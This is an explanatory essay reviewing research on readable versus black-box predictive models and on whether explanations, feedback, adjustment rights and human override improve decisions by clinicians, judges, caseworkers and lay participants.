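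Her group tried this with Mirai, a black-box network from 2021 that estimates the risk of breast cancer one to five years ahead from four X-ray views. When they used the image of the left breast for both sides in 120 cases, Mirai predicted low risk. This suggested that it relied mainly on differences between the two breasts. They kept Mirai's early layers and replaced the complex final stage with a very simple detector of asymmetry. The result, AsymMirai, shows where the breasts differ, so a radiologist can see when a score comes from an implant or a badly aligned image.

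Rudin's slides plot the performance of the two models side by side but don't quantify the difference. AsymMirai is also only partly readable, because nobody can follow how the early layers turn pixels into the features it compares.

For other images and for signals such as heart traces, Rudin suggests trying prototype networks, which match parts of a new image to parts of training images and show the user the match. Her claim here is much weaker than the one she makes for tables. Concept bottleneck models usually lose accuracy if their list of concepts leaves out something in the image that helps predict the outcome.

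Noise matters, but so does how distinct the categories are. The labels in a well-known test collection of handwritten digits are not noisy, yet almost any method can recognise the digits because they look so different from one another.

Rudin's slides say of language, "I don't know the answer." For decision support, the main problem may be that a black box can use text that a readable model can't take in. If the nurses' notes mention that a patient seems confused, a language model has information that the points score lacks, so part of its advantage comes from the extra data. The hospital could narrow the gap by having the language model extract a few facts from the notes and using them as inputs to the score. A doctor could check each extracted fact against the notes, but that wouldn't reveal what the language model had missed.

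### What one percentage point costs

A model that is one percentage point less accurate makes ten more errors per 1,000 people, but the cost depends on the kind of error. Suppose a lender assesses 10,000 applicants, loses €5,000 on each loan that defaults and forgoes €500 for each good customer it refuses. The 100 additional errors would cost €50,000 if they were all refusals of good customers and €500,000 if they were all loans that default.

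A less accurate model can even be the better one. On the ward, card C is 0.9 percentage points less accurate than card A but misses two fewer patients per 1,000. Card A is slightly better if missing a patient is considered as bad as five false alarms, but card C is better if it is considered as bad as six.

Differences in AUC can't be converted into money until someone sets a threshold, because AUC averages over every possible threshold. Older summaries are no easier to use. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. If predictive power means the reduction in errors compared with a crude guess, and a complex model cuts the error rate from 30% to 20%, a simple model with 90% of its power would cut it to 21%.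 Whether that extra percentage point of error matters depends on whom the errors affect.

A readable model also helps people find errors, as it did for the engineers in the manhole project. This benefit has to be weighed against any loss of accuracy, but a comparison on a fixed set of records leaves it out.

### A comparison for one hospital

The hospital can measure the difference directly on its own ward. It would give every model the same inputs, train them on records up to last year and test them on this year's patients. TabArena leaves out data that change over time, so its ratings don't show which model would stay most accurate from one year to the next. The readable models should include an additive model and an optimised scorecard or tree, and the black boxes should include boosted trees and a current pretrained model. Rudin and her co-authors advise analysts to find out what a black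 box can achieve and then try to match it with a readable model. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what each step in complexity adds. Either order works if the analysts put equal effort into both kinds of model.

The hospital should then add up the harm from the errors at the threshold it intends to use, and check rare groups of patients separately. It should also decide in advance how large a loss it would accept, because after seeing the results it could call almost any loss small.

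A hospital needs enough patients to test whether a readable model is less accurate than another model. Suppose that for 6% of patients one model is right and the other wrong. With 1,000 patients, the measured difference in accuracy is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way, which is too much to detect a loss of one point. Reducing the uncertainty to one point takes about 2,300 patients, and reducing it to half a point takes about 9,200. A small hospital would have to pool its records with others or accept that it can't detect such small differences.

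If the readable model is less accurate than the black box by more than the hospital will accept, the analysts should find the patients who account for the difference before rejecting the model. These patients may share a feature that the score could include, such as a combination of two inputs. The analysts also have to repeat the comparison when a much better black box appears, which has lately happened within months for tabular data.

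## Does seeing how a model works improve expert decisions?

A readable model that is slightly less accurate than a black box could still lead to better decisions if seeing the points behind a score helps doctors use it more wisely. Researchers usually test this by showing some people how a model works, hiding it from others, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

### Four outcomes

Seeing the points behind the hospital's score might help a doctor in four ways:

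- She can predict which patients it will flag.
- She follows it when it is right.
- She catches it when it is wrong.
- Her final decisions are better.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice and under-reliance when they reject right advice. The quality of the final decisions depends on both. Suppose the score is right for a share a of patients, and the doctor follows a share f of its right outputs and rejects a share c of its wrong ones. If the decision is a simple yes or no, the share of patients for whom she decides correctly is

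$$a f + (1-a)\,c$$

Suppose a score is right for 80% of patients, and a clinician follows 90% of its right outputs and catches 40% of its wrong ones. She is then right for 72% + 8% = 80% of patients, no better than the score alone. If seeing the points behind the score makes her follow 95% of the right outputs but catch only 20% of the wrong ones, she is still right for 76% + 4% = 80%. An experiment that measured only how many final decisions were right would miss this change, although the mistakes would now affect different patients.

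As with the Durham police and HART, agreement with the score doesn't prove that the doctor relied on it. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Comparing the two decisions shows what the advice changed, but this method also makes people look at the case before the advice, which a busy doctor might not do.

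### Apartment prices with a visible or hidden model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues separated the four outcomes in a series of experiments with 3,800 lay participants recruited online. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and, with one exception, the same predicted price.

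Some participants learned that the model used two of the facts, others that it used all eight, and half of each group could see how much each fact counted. The two models gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from what participants saw of the model.

The model with two inputs added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. These weights work for ordinary apartments, but the researchers also included two unusual ones. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which they invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, nearly as much as its floor area did. A participant who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a price well below the model's.

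In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and saw what each had sold for. They then went through twelve new apartments, with the two unusual ones last. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group practised and estimated the prices without a model.

Participants who saw the small model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the eight-input model were worst, even though they could see all its weights.

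For ordinary apartments, people who saw the small model followed it no more closely than people with the large hidden model followed theirs, though they said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The experiment was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. Following the model more closely would have helped, because its predictions were more accurate on average than the participants' own estimates.

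Seeing the model's weights made its worst mistake, an excessive price for the apartment with three bathrooms, harder to catch. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than those who couldn't. The result was less clear for the apartment with two bathrooms, where the estimates of participants who saw the weights were not significantly closer to the model's price but were further from the real one.

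On ordinary apartments, people with a model made more accurate final estimates than people without one, and how the model was presented made no meaningful difference. On the apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model were more accurate.

The researchers then varied the set-up three times:

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did people follow the small visible model more closely? | Did visibility make large mistakes harder to catch? |
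|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | No | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US median | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates of all prices before seeing the model | No | No |
| 4 | 800 | A warning about unusual apartments, for half the participants | Not tested | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The third experiment measured how far people moved their estimates towards the model's prediction. If someone first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, she has moved half the way, which is a "weight of advice" of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one. It also did not differ significantly when the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a "human expert" rather than a model.

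This time, seeing the model's weights did not make its mistakes harder to catch. The researchers suspected that people who had already priced an apartment themselves had noticed its odd layout, whereas in the earlier experiments the display of weights had distracted participants from it. To test this, they showed half the participants in the fourth experiment a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the weights again kept their estimates too close to the model's. With it, both groups did better and the difference between them disappeared.

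Distraction fits these results better than two other explanations. One is that people's own guesses of the model's output influenced their prices. In the first two experiments, those guesses were still on the screen when people gave their price, and those who understood the model had guessed high. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step. The other explanation is that people accept a rule more readily once they have seen it and find it sensible. If so, they would also have followed the visible model more closely on ordinary apartments, and they didn't.

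The warning worked partly because the researchers knew which apartments were unusual. Software could warn a doctor when a patient's combination of values is rare in past records, but it could not warn about facts that aren't among its inputs, such as a patient's refusal of intensive treatment.

The visible weights were very useful to the researchers themselves, who saw at a glance that the model would overprice extra bathrooms and chose the two unusual apartments for that reason. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The doctors who recognised the danger of the asthma rule were in a similar position, because they were discussing what a model had learned instead of using it to treat one patient after another.

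### Data scientists looking for faults

People who look for faults in a readable model can still miss most of them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model with its curves, and five had boosted trees with SHAP explanations. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find. In one, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as poorly designed software might do with missing values, so predicted income jumped at that age.

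On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong at age 38, and one noticed that the data listed the same kind of government job under three names. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, again randomly assigning each to one of the two tools. Those with the additive model read the charts more accurately and with less effort than those with SHAP. This supports the case for readable models, but Rich Caruana, who co-wrote the study, helped develop this kind of additive model and so had an interest in the result.

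The researchers showed about half the participants charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the additive model. But they were no more likely than the others to voice suspicions about it, and they rated it just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds thought it was ready.

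Every participant had one of the tools, so the study can't show whether people would have found fewer faults without one. Unlike the doctors in the pneumonia project, they also had no special knowledge of their subject, which was people's incomes in 1994.

### Clinicians choosing antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on people with the relevant training. In an online experiment, 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation, which was right in eight cases and wrong in four. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control how often they were wrong.

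Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0), and a clinician's score was the specialists' most common rating for the drug they chose. Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, or with prescribing rules from specialists, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients who can't sleep. The rest came with a placebo explanation, which was only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.

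| Case | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 |
| Right advice, all versions | 0.384 |
| Wrong advice, all versions | 0.299 |
| Wrong advice, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong advice, placebo | 0.311 |
| Wrong advice, prescribing rules | 0.327 |
| Wrong advice, four facts from the history | 0.262 |

The clinicians would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation, but with advice they averaged 0.356, almost exactly the same as without it. Correct advice raised their score by 0.027, too little to be statistically significant, and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058. Because correct advice was twice as common, the two effects cancelled out. The clinicians were about as confident in their choices after wrong advice as they were without any.

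Explanations made little difference when the advice was right. Clinicians scored 0.397 with the four facts and 0.394 with no explanation. When the advice was wrong, they scored lowest with the four facts, at 0.262, which was significantly below their score without advice. This doesn't establish that the explanation did harm, because wrong advice with no explanation had already lowered the score to 0.298. The explanation's own effect is the remaining difference of 0.036. Based on the published ranges, that figure is uncertain by roughly 0.07 either way, so the explanation may have made no difference. None of the explanations in the experiment reliably protected clinicians from bad advice.

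Several features of the study probably kept the clinicians from making good use of the advice. The researchers presented each recommendation as the work of a different model, so the clinicians couldn't learn how far to trust any of them. The specialists' ratings were a consensus opinion, and a clinician who disagreed with it may have had good reasons. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug in 5% of cases, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it. Greater familiarity also went with lower scores, so general knowledge of the technology didn't help people use this advice.

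### An explanation that people could check

Heat maps gave a much better result in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). In its experiments, domain experts did a real task from their work with either a black-box AI or an AI with heat maps. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate with heat maps was a fifth of the rate with the black box.

The difference from the antidepressant study may be that inspectors could use the explanation to check the AI's advice. A heat map shows an inspector where to look for a defect, and if he finds none, he has a reason to overrule the AI. A psychiatrist who reads that a recommendation reflects the patient's insomnia and age already knows both facts. They are true whether or not the drug is a good choice, so they don't help her test the advice. Heat maps probably lose much of this advantage when the marked area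 is hard to interpret, as with the lung scan that might show either a tumour or a surgeon's tube.

### What the combined studies show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the typical spread of the results, which gives a measure called Hedges' g. A value around 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

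Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the experiments they cite shows both patterns with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
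|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Whether the hospital's doctors are better than the score may therefore matter more than whether they can see how the score works.

Neither explanations nor the type of participant made a significant difference in the pooled results. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations. An earlier, smaller meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers also found no significant difference between AI with explanations and AI output alone, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023).

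The average effect can be near zero even if some explanations help and others harm, and the pooled results varied greatly. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of explanations may depend on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for such a factor in the same 74 papers. They found that the typical experiment consisted of one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether the participant's answers had been correct. Only ten of the papers included any conditions with feedback. The results below, from a version revised in August 2026, compare people using AI with the better of the two alone:

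| | Effect (g) | Plausible range | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

One interpretation is that explanations are useful only to people who can learn how much to rely on them. Someone who sees the correct answer after each case may notice, for instance, that the AI tends to be wrong when it relies on a certain input. Someone without that feedback can judge only whether the explanation sounds plausible.

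The evidence for this is still weak. None of the 74 papers compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. There are also only 24 results, and the range for them includes zero. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

People also learn from feedback only about the kinds of cases they see. The participants who priced apartments learned the real prices during practice, but those who could see the model still missed its worst mistake. The practice apartments were meant to be representative, so participants probably didn't learn from them how the model priced an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

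Feedback is much harder to get on a ward than in an experiment. If a doctor moves a flagged patient to closer monitoring and the patient stays well, either the flag was wrong or the extra care worked, and the doctor can't tell which. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. Doctors could practise on past cases with known outcomes, but those outcomes would also reflect the care the patients received.

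### Written explanations and judges that are models

Language models can turn SHAP credits into a paragraph of plain English, and these paragraphs score highly for clarity and plausibility. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether they also improve judgements. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both wrote the explanations and made the judgements, and no people took part.

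In four experiments, the judges assessed forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, for example by estimating how wrong a forecast was or predicting how it would change if an input changed. They were no more accurate with the written explanations than without them. In the first experiment, their average confidence when they were wrong rose from 3.46 out of 5 with only the basic data to 3.90 with all the material, including the written explanation. An explanation written for a different week worked about as well as the one for the correct week.

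In the fifth experiment, the researchers falsified some of the inputs so that cold weeks appeared to follow low consumption and warm weeks appeared to follow high consumption. When the judges had no written explanation, they recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable, compared with only 15% when they had one. For the genuine weeks, they correctly accepted 95% of forecasts without the explanation and 98% with it. The explanation seems to have made them more likely to answer "reliable" whether or not the inputs were falsified.

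These results are a warning for hospitals that want one language model to check another's work, but they are poor evidence about doctors. Lukassen and colleagues think the problem could be worse with people, who are easily impressed by fluent writing, but say that studies have yet to show this. Doctors might, however, be better at noticing that a value makes no sense, since the two models missed 70% of the forecasts with falsified inputs even without the text.

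### From lay participants to doctors

Most of the research involves people without the relevant training. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and 20 of the 22 used novices. Nearly half gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven used simulated AI, as the antidepressant study did.

Simulation lets researchers decide how often the advice is wrong, but invented explanations may be tidier than those from real software. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 studies with simulated AI from their review of healthcare research, reasoning that real models and explanation methods have limitations that a design must take into account. That rule would also exclude the antidepressant study.

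It is hard to say whether doctors would do better or worse than the people who priced apartments. A doctor knows her field and is more likely to recognise an odd case. But the lay participants knew enough to recognise the odd apartment, since those without a model gave it a lower price. Those with a model seem not to have paid enough attention, and a doctor at the end of a night shift may not either. She also sees many more patients than the 12 apartments in the experiment, and she may stop reading the points after the first week.

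The measures that seem to work direct people's attention to the case instead of the model. The warning about unusual apartments did this, and asking for an estimate first probably did too. Raees and Papangelis report good results for "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, but no effect for explanations that list the important inputs or show similar cases. Telling people where a model is weak may also help. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a control task.

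Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, though they haven't tested this. The hospital could do this and still use a readable score. A group of doctors would study the points before the hospital adopts the score. On the ward, the screen would show the flag and, if the patient's values are unusual, a warning. It would show the points only on request. Before settling on this design, the hospital should use test cases to compare it with a screen that always shows the points.

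## Do user choice and override improve decisions?

Allowing people to adjust or override a model could improve decisions by making them more willing to use it, or by letting them correct its mistakes. Experiments need to measure these effects separately, because people may use a good model more often and still make its predictions worse. Most experiments on the subject start from algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use a model even when it predicts better than they do.

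### Small adjustments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether letting people adjust a model's forecasts, a form of outcome control, reduces their reluctance to use it. In one experiment, 288 people forecast the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could also use a model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to decide at the start whether to rely on the model or on their own judgement, and those who chose their own never saw the model's forecasts.

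Only 32% of people chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The size of the permitted change made little difference. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose a model they couldn't adjust, while 71% chose one they could move by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% chose one they could move by up to 2. People who could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 5 on average.

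People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used it. In another of the group's experiments, people tried one method for ten forecasts and then chose a method for the next ten. These were their average errors in the second round:

| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
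| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own judgement, without seeing the model | 24.5 |

The gap between the top two rows is small enough to be due to chance. The result in the bottom row may be partly due to who chose that method, since careless people may have been more likely to rely on themselves.

Combining these errors with the 32% and 76% from the first experiment gives a rough estimate of how much adjustment helps. If 32% use a fixed model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 = 22.5. If 76% use a model they can adjust slightly, it is 0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5 = 19.5. Allowing adjustments would lower the average error as long as the error of those using the adjustable model stayed below about 21.8. But if everyone had to use the fixed model, the average error would be lower than in either case, at 18.2.

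The case for adjustment in these experiments therefore depends on people being free to refuse the model. The hospital's doctors can't refuse it in the same way, because the software shows them the flag whether they want it or not. They can still ignore the flag, so their willingness to use it matters, but a single choice at the start of an experiment is a poor measure of what they do on the ward.

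### A replication with a readable model

Dietvorst and colleagues told people nothing about how their model worked. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with an additive model and showed its curves to about half of their 280 participants. Participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather and the time. Average demand was 190 bicycles, and the model was off by about 80.

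Among the 180 people who had to choose between the model and their own judgement, 73.9% of those who could change the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't. Seeing the curves made no significant difference to this choice (63.9% of those who saw them chose the model, against 60.2% of those who didn't). People who saw the curves made slightly smaller errors (108.8 against 115.9), but this could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect such a small effect reliably. They showed the curves only once, before the predictions began, so the experiment provides little evidence about a screen that explains each case.

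The remaining 100 people always saw the model's predictions and could change them as much as they liked.

| What people could do | People | Average error (bicycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model unchanged or not at all | 92 | 128.3 |
| Change it by up to 50 or not use it | 88 | 109.5 |
| Change it freely | 100 | 100.0 |
| Model alone | – | about 80 |

The groups with more freedom seem to have predicted better, perhaps because everyone with full freedom saw the model's predictions, whereas the other groups include people who had rejected the model. If the 47 people who used the fixed model were off by about 80 bicycles on average, the other 45 in their group must have been off by about 179. If the people who rejected the adjustable model did equally badly, those who used it were off by about 85. On this rough estimate, limited changes added about 5 bicycles to the model's error and unlimited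 changes added about 20. Participants in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues also did better with limited adjustments than with free ones.

Sixty-eight people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that this helped them find the model's shortcomings. About 165 people could both see and change the predictions, so roughly two in five of them beat the model. Luck may explain part of this result, since someone who makes small changes at random will sometimes beat the model too.

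### Choosing how the model is built

Process control gives users a say in how a model is built, before it makes any predictions. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, let online participants choose the model's training algorithm or its inputs. Choosing the algorithm reduced aversion, but choosing the inputs did not. People with both process and outcome control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one. The study also repeated the earlier test of outcome control and only partly confirmed its results.

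The difference between choosing algorithms and choosing inputs is hard to explain if people value control because it lets them use what they know. Few online participants likely had good reasons to prefer one training algorithm to another, but most people have opinions about which facts matter. Simply having a choice may have made them more willing. For expert users, choosing inputs probably matters more than choosing algorithms. A doctor who knows that nurses guess the breathing rate can improve a model by removing that input, but she has no comparable knowledge about algorithms.

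Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tested whether people do better with a model that suits them. They trained 92 similarly accurate additive models of bicycle rentals. The models differed in their inputs, the detail of their curves and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. The 108 participants, all with management experience, rated how helpful various models were for drawing conclusions about the business. Software then used these ratings to choose a model for 53 of them, while the other 55 got one at random.

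Both groups wrote five conclusions, and the researchers scored each from 0 to 6 for how specific it was, how well it fitted the business and how many factors it combined. The average was 1.82 with a matched model and 1.88 with a random one, so matching made no detectable difference. People with a matched model didn't find it significantly more useful or easier to use either. The experiment measured what people could learn from a model rather than the accuracy of their decisions.

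The 53 people with matched models ended up with 44 different ones, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as a sign of distinct preferences. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because assigning 53 people to 92 models at random would produce about 40 different ones. Their finding that individuals rated certain features consistently is better evidence. Even so, a hospital that lets doctors choose among scorecards shouldn't expect better decisions merely because each doctor likes the one she uses.

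### More confidence, slightly worse forecasts

People who are free to change a model's output don't necessarily change the outputs that are most wrong. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the maths-test task to 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants chose between estimates from a model and estimates from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the estimates unchanged, they preferred the model in 66% of choices. Being allowed to adjust the estimates raised this share by 7 percentage points. The increase is much smaller than in the earlier experiments, but here nobody could choose to work without advice.

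People who could adjust the estimates had an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for those who couldn't. They changed 64% of the better estimates but only 60% of the worst quarter. Their changes to the worst estimates were also smaller, at 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the better ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed to act as an emergency brake.

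Participants had little chance of spotting the model's errors, because they saw only the nine facts the model used. If a student with a weak profile did brilliantly on the test, the model's estimate would be far too low, but nothing in the profile would show it. Participants also got no feedback on their forecasts. The experiment shows that people shouldn't adjust a model's estimates when they have no extra information. It is weaker evidence about people who do, such as a doctor who has just examined the patient.

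Being allowed to adjust the model also made people more confident in the estimates they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41), although those estimates were slightly worse. Similarly, when Dietvorst and colleagues told people how large their errors had been, those who had to use the model unchanged became less satisfied with their method and less confident in it, while those who could adjust it kept more of their satisfaction and confidence, even though they had not done better. This tolerance is useful if it stops people from abandoning a good model after one mistake, but it could also stop them from noticing that their own changes do harm.

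### Professionals and a biased system

In an experiment reported in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own biases still affected their decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

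They probably couldn't have done much better by judging one case at a time. If a system recommends a man over a slightly better qualified woman, the recommendation may look reasonable, since people can easily disagree about which candidate is better. The bias shows up only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations. An organisation can make that comparison before it adopts the system, which supports Green's argument that organisations shouldn't rely on individual overseers to make up for a faulty tool.

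### Cadets and the public

Training may help people resist wrong advice when they can see the evidence for themselves. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age, from nine countries, who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easy rounds, the picture always showed enough to tell whether the advice was wrong.

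Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the easy rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and results in practice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets switched more often when the AI's training and testing had been extensive (8.5% of cases) than when it was still being tested (4.6%), but this made little difference to the public.

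Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Differences in skill and timing could also explain it. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for this difference in skill. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI.

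The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, about as often as the public (45.1%). These figures probably overstate how reluctant people were, because they appear to include rounds where the person's first answer was already right, and keeping an answer the AI agrees with isn't rejecting its advice. The 516 rounds counted for the cadets almost exactly match the number of easy rounds with AI advice, whether or not the first answer was right.

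### Judges who override risk scores

Laboratory tasks have known answers, but when a judge overrides a risk score and detains a defendant, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. To address this, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges who were assigned similar defendants more or less by chance. If one judge releases more people than another, the difference in later misconduct shows how risky those additional people were.

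They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. An average over all the judges would have hidden this difference. The difference suggests that the right to override is very useful for some judges, and that a court would have to measure each judge's results to identify them.

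Overrides can treat groups unequally even if the score does not. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where a law required judges to consider a risk score and recommended release without a cash payment for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white defendants at moderate risk. Any information judges had about individual defendants that the score left out could explain this gap only if it differed systematically by race.

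### Child-welfare screeners

Workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better at overriding wrong scores. They take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator, with the help of a score that predicts the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores workers had seen with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

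Unlike the people forecasting maths scores, the screeners had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the case. The faults were also mistakes in calculation, which are probably easier to notice than bad predictions that were calculated correctly.

In the same county, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that the workers' decisions reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated was 9%, but would have been 20% if it had followed the algorithm alone. A smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were more accurate, but it is the opposite of what happened in Kentucky. Whether overrides make treatment more or less equal evidently depends on who makes them and how.

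### Why people let a wrong score stand

Staff in many public offices rarely override automated assessments. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials depart from its assessment in 3.2% of cases, although only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend.

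These figures don't show how many mistakes the officials missed. The 3.2% covers all assessments, including those of prisoners rated as low-risk, for whom the system may usually be right. A group in which 18% reoffend may also be much riskier than prisoners on average. Officials would need to know the 18% figure to judge whether "high risk" was a sensible label, but Agudo and colleagues think most probably don't know it, because the system doesn't display it.

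The screen's layout may also discourage disagreement. Officials see the system's assessment first, with one button to confirm it and another to modify it, and never have to form their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues imitated this sequence in experiments with lay people in Spain, who judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. In one experiment with 150 people, the AI's assessment was right in two cases and wrong in the third. Wrong assessments made people's judgements less accurate, especially if they saw the assessment before deciding.

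AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that clerks in Polish employment offices had questioned fewer than one in 100 of the categories the profiling system assigned to job seekers. The reasons lay in how the offices were run. Given the workloads and pressure from managers that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) described, the low rate doesn't show how often clerks agreed with the system.

A heavy workload can keep an adviser from using her right to correct a system's decisions. Suppose she sees 20 people a day and the system puts two of them in the wrong category. Correcting a category takes her 15 minutes, so the two corrections take half an hour. But she doesn't know in advance which two are wrong, and checking all 20 categories at five minutes each takes another 100 minutes. If her office gives her time for the corrections but not for the checks, she can hardly use that right.

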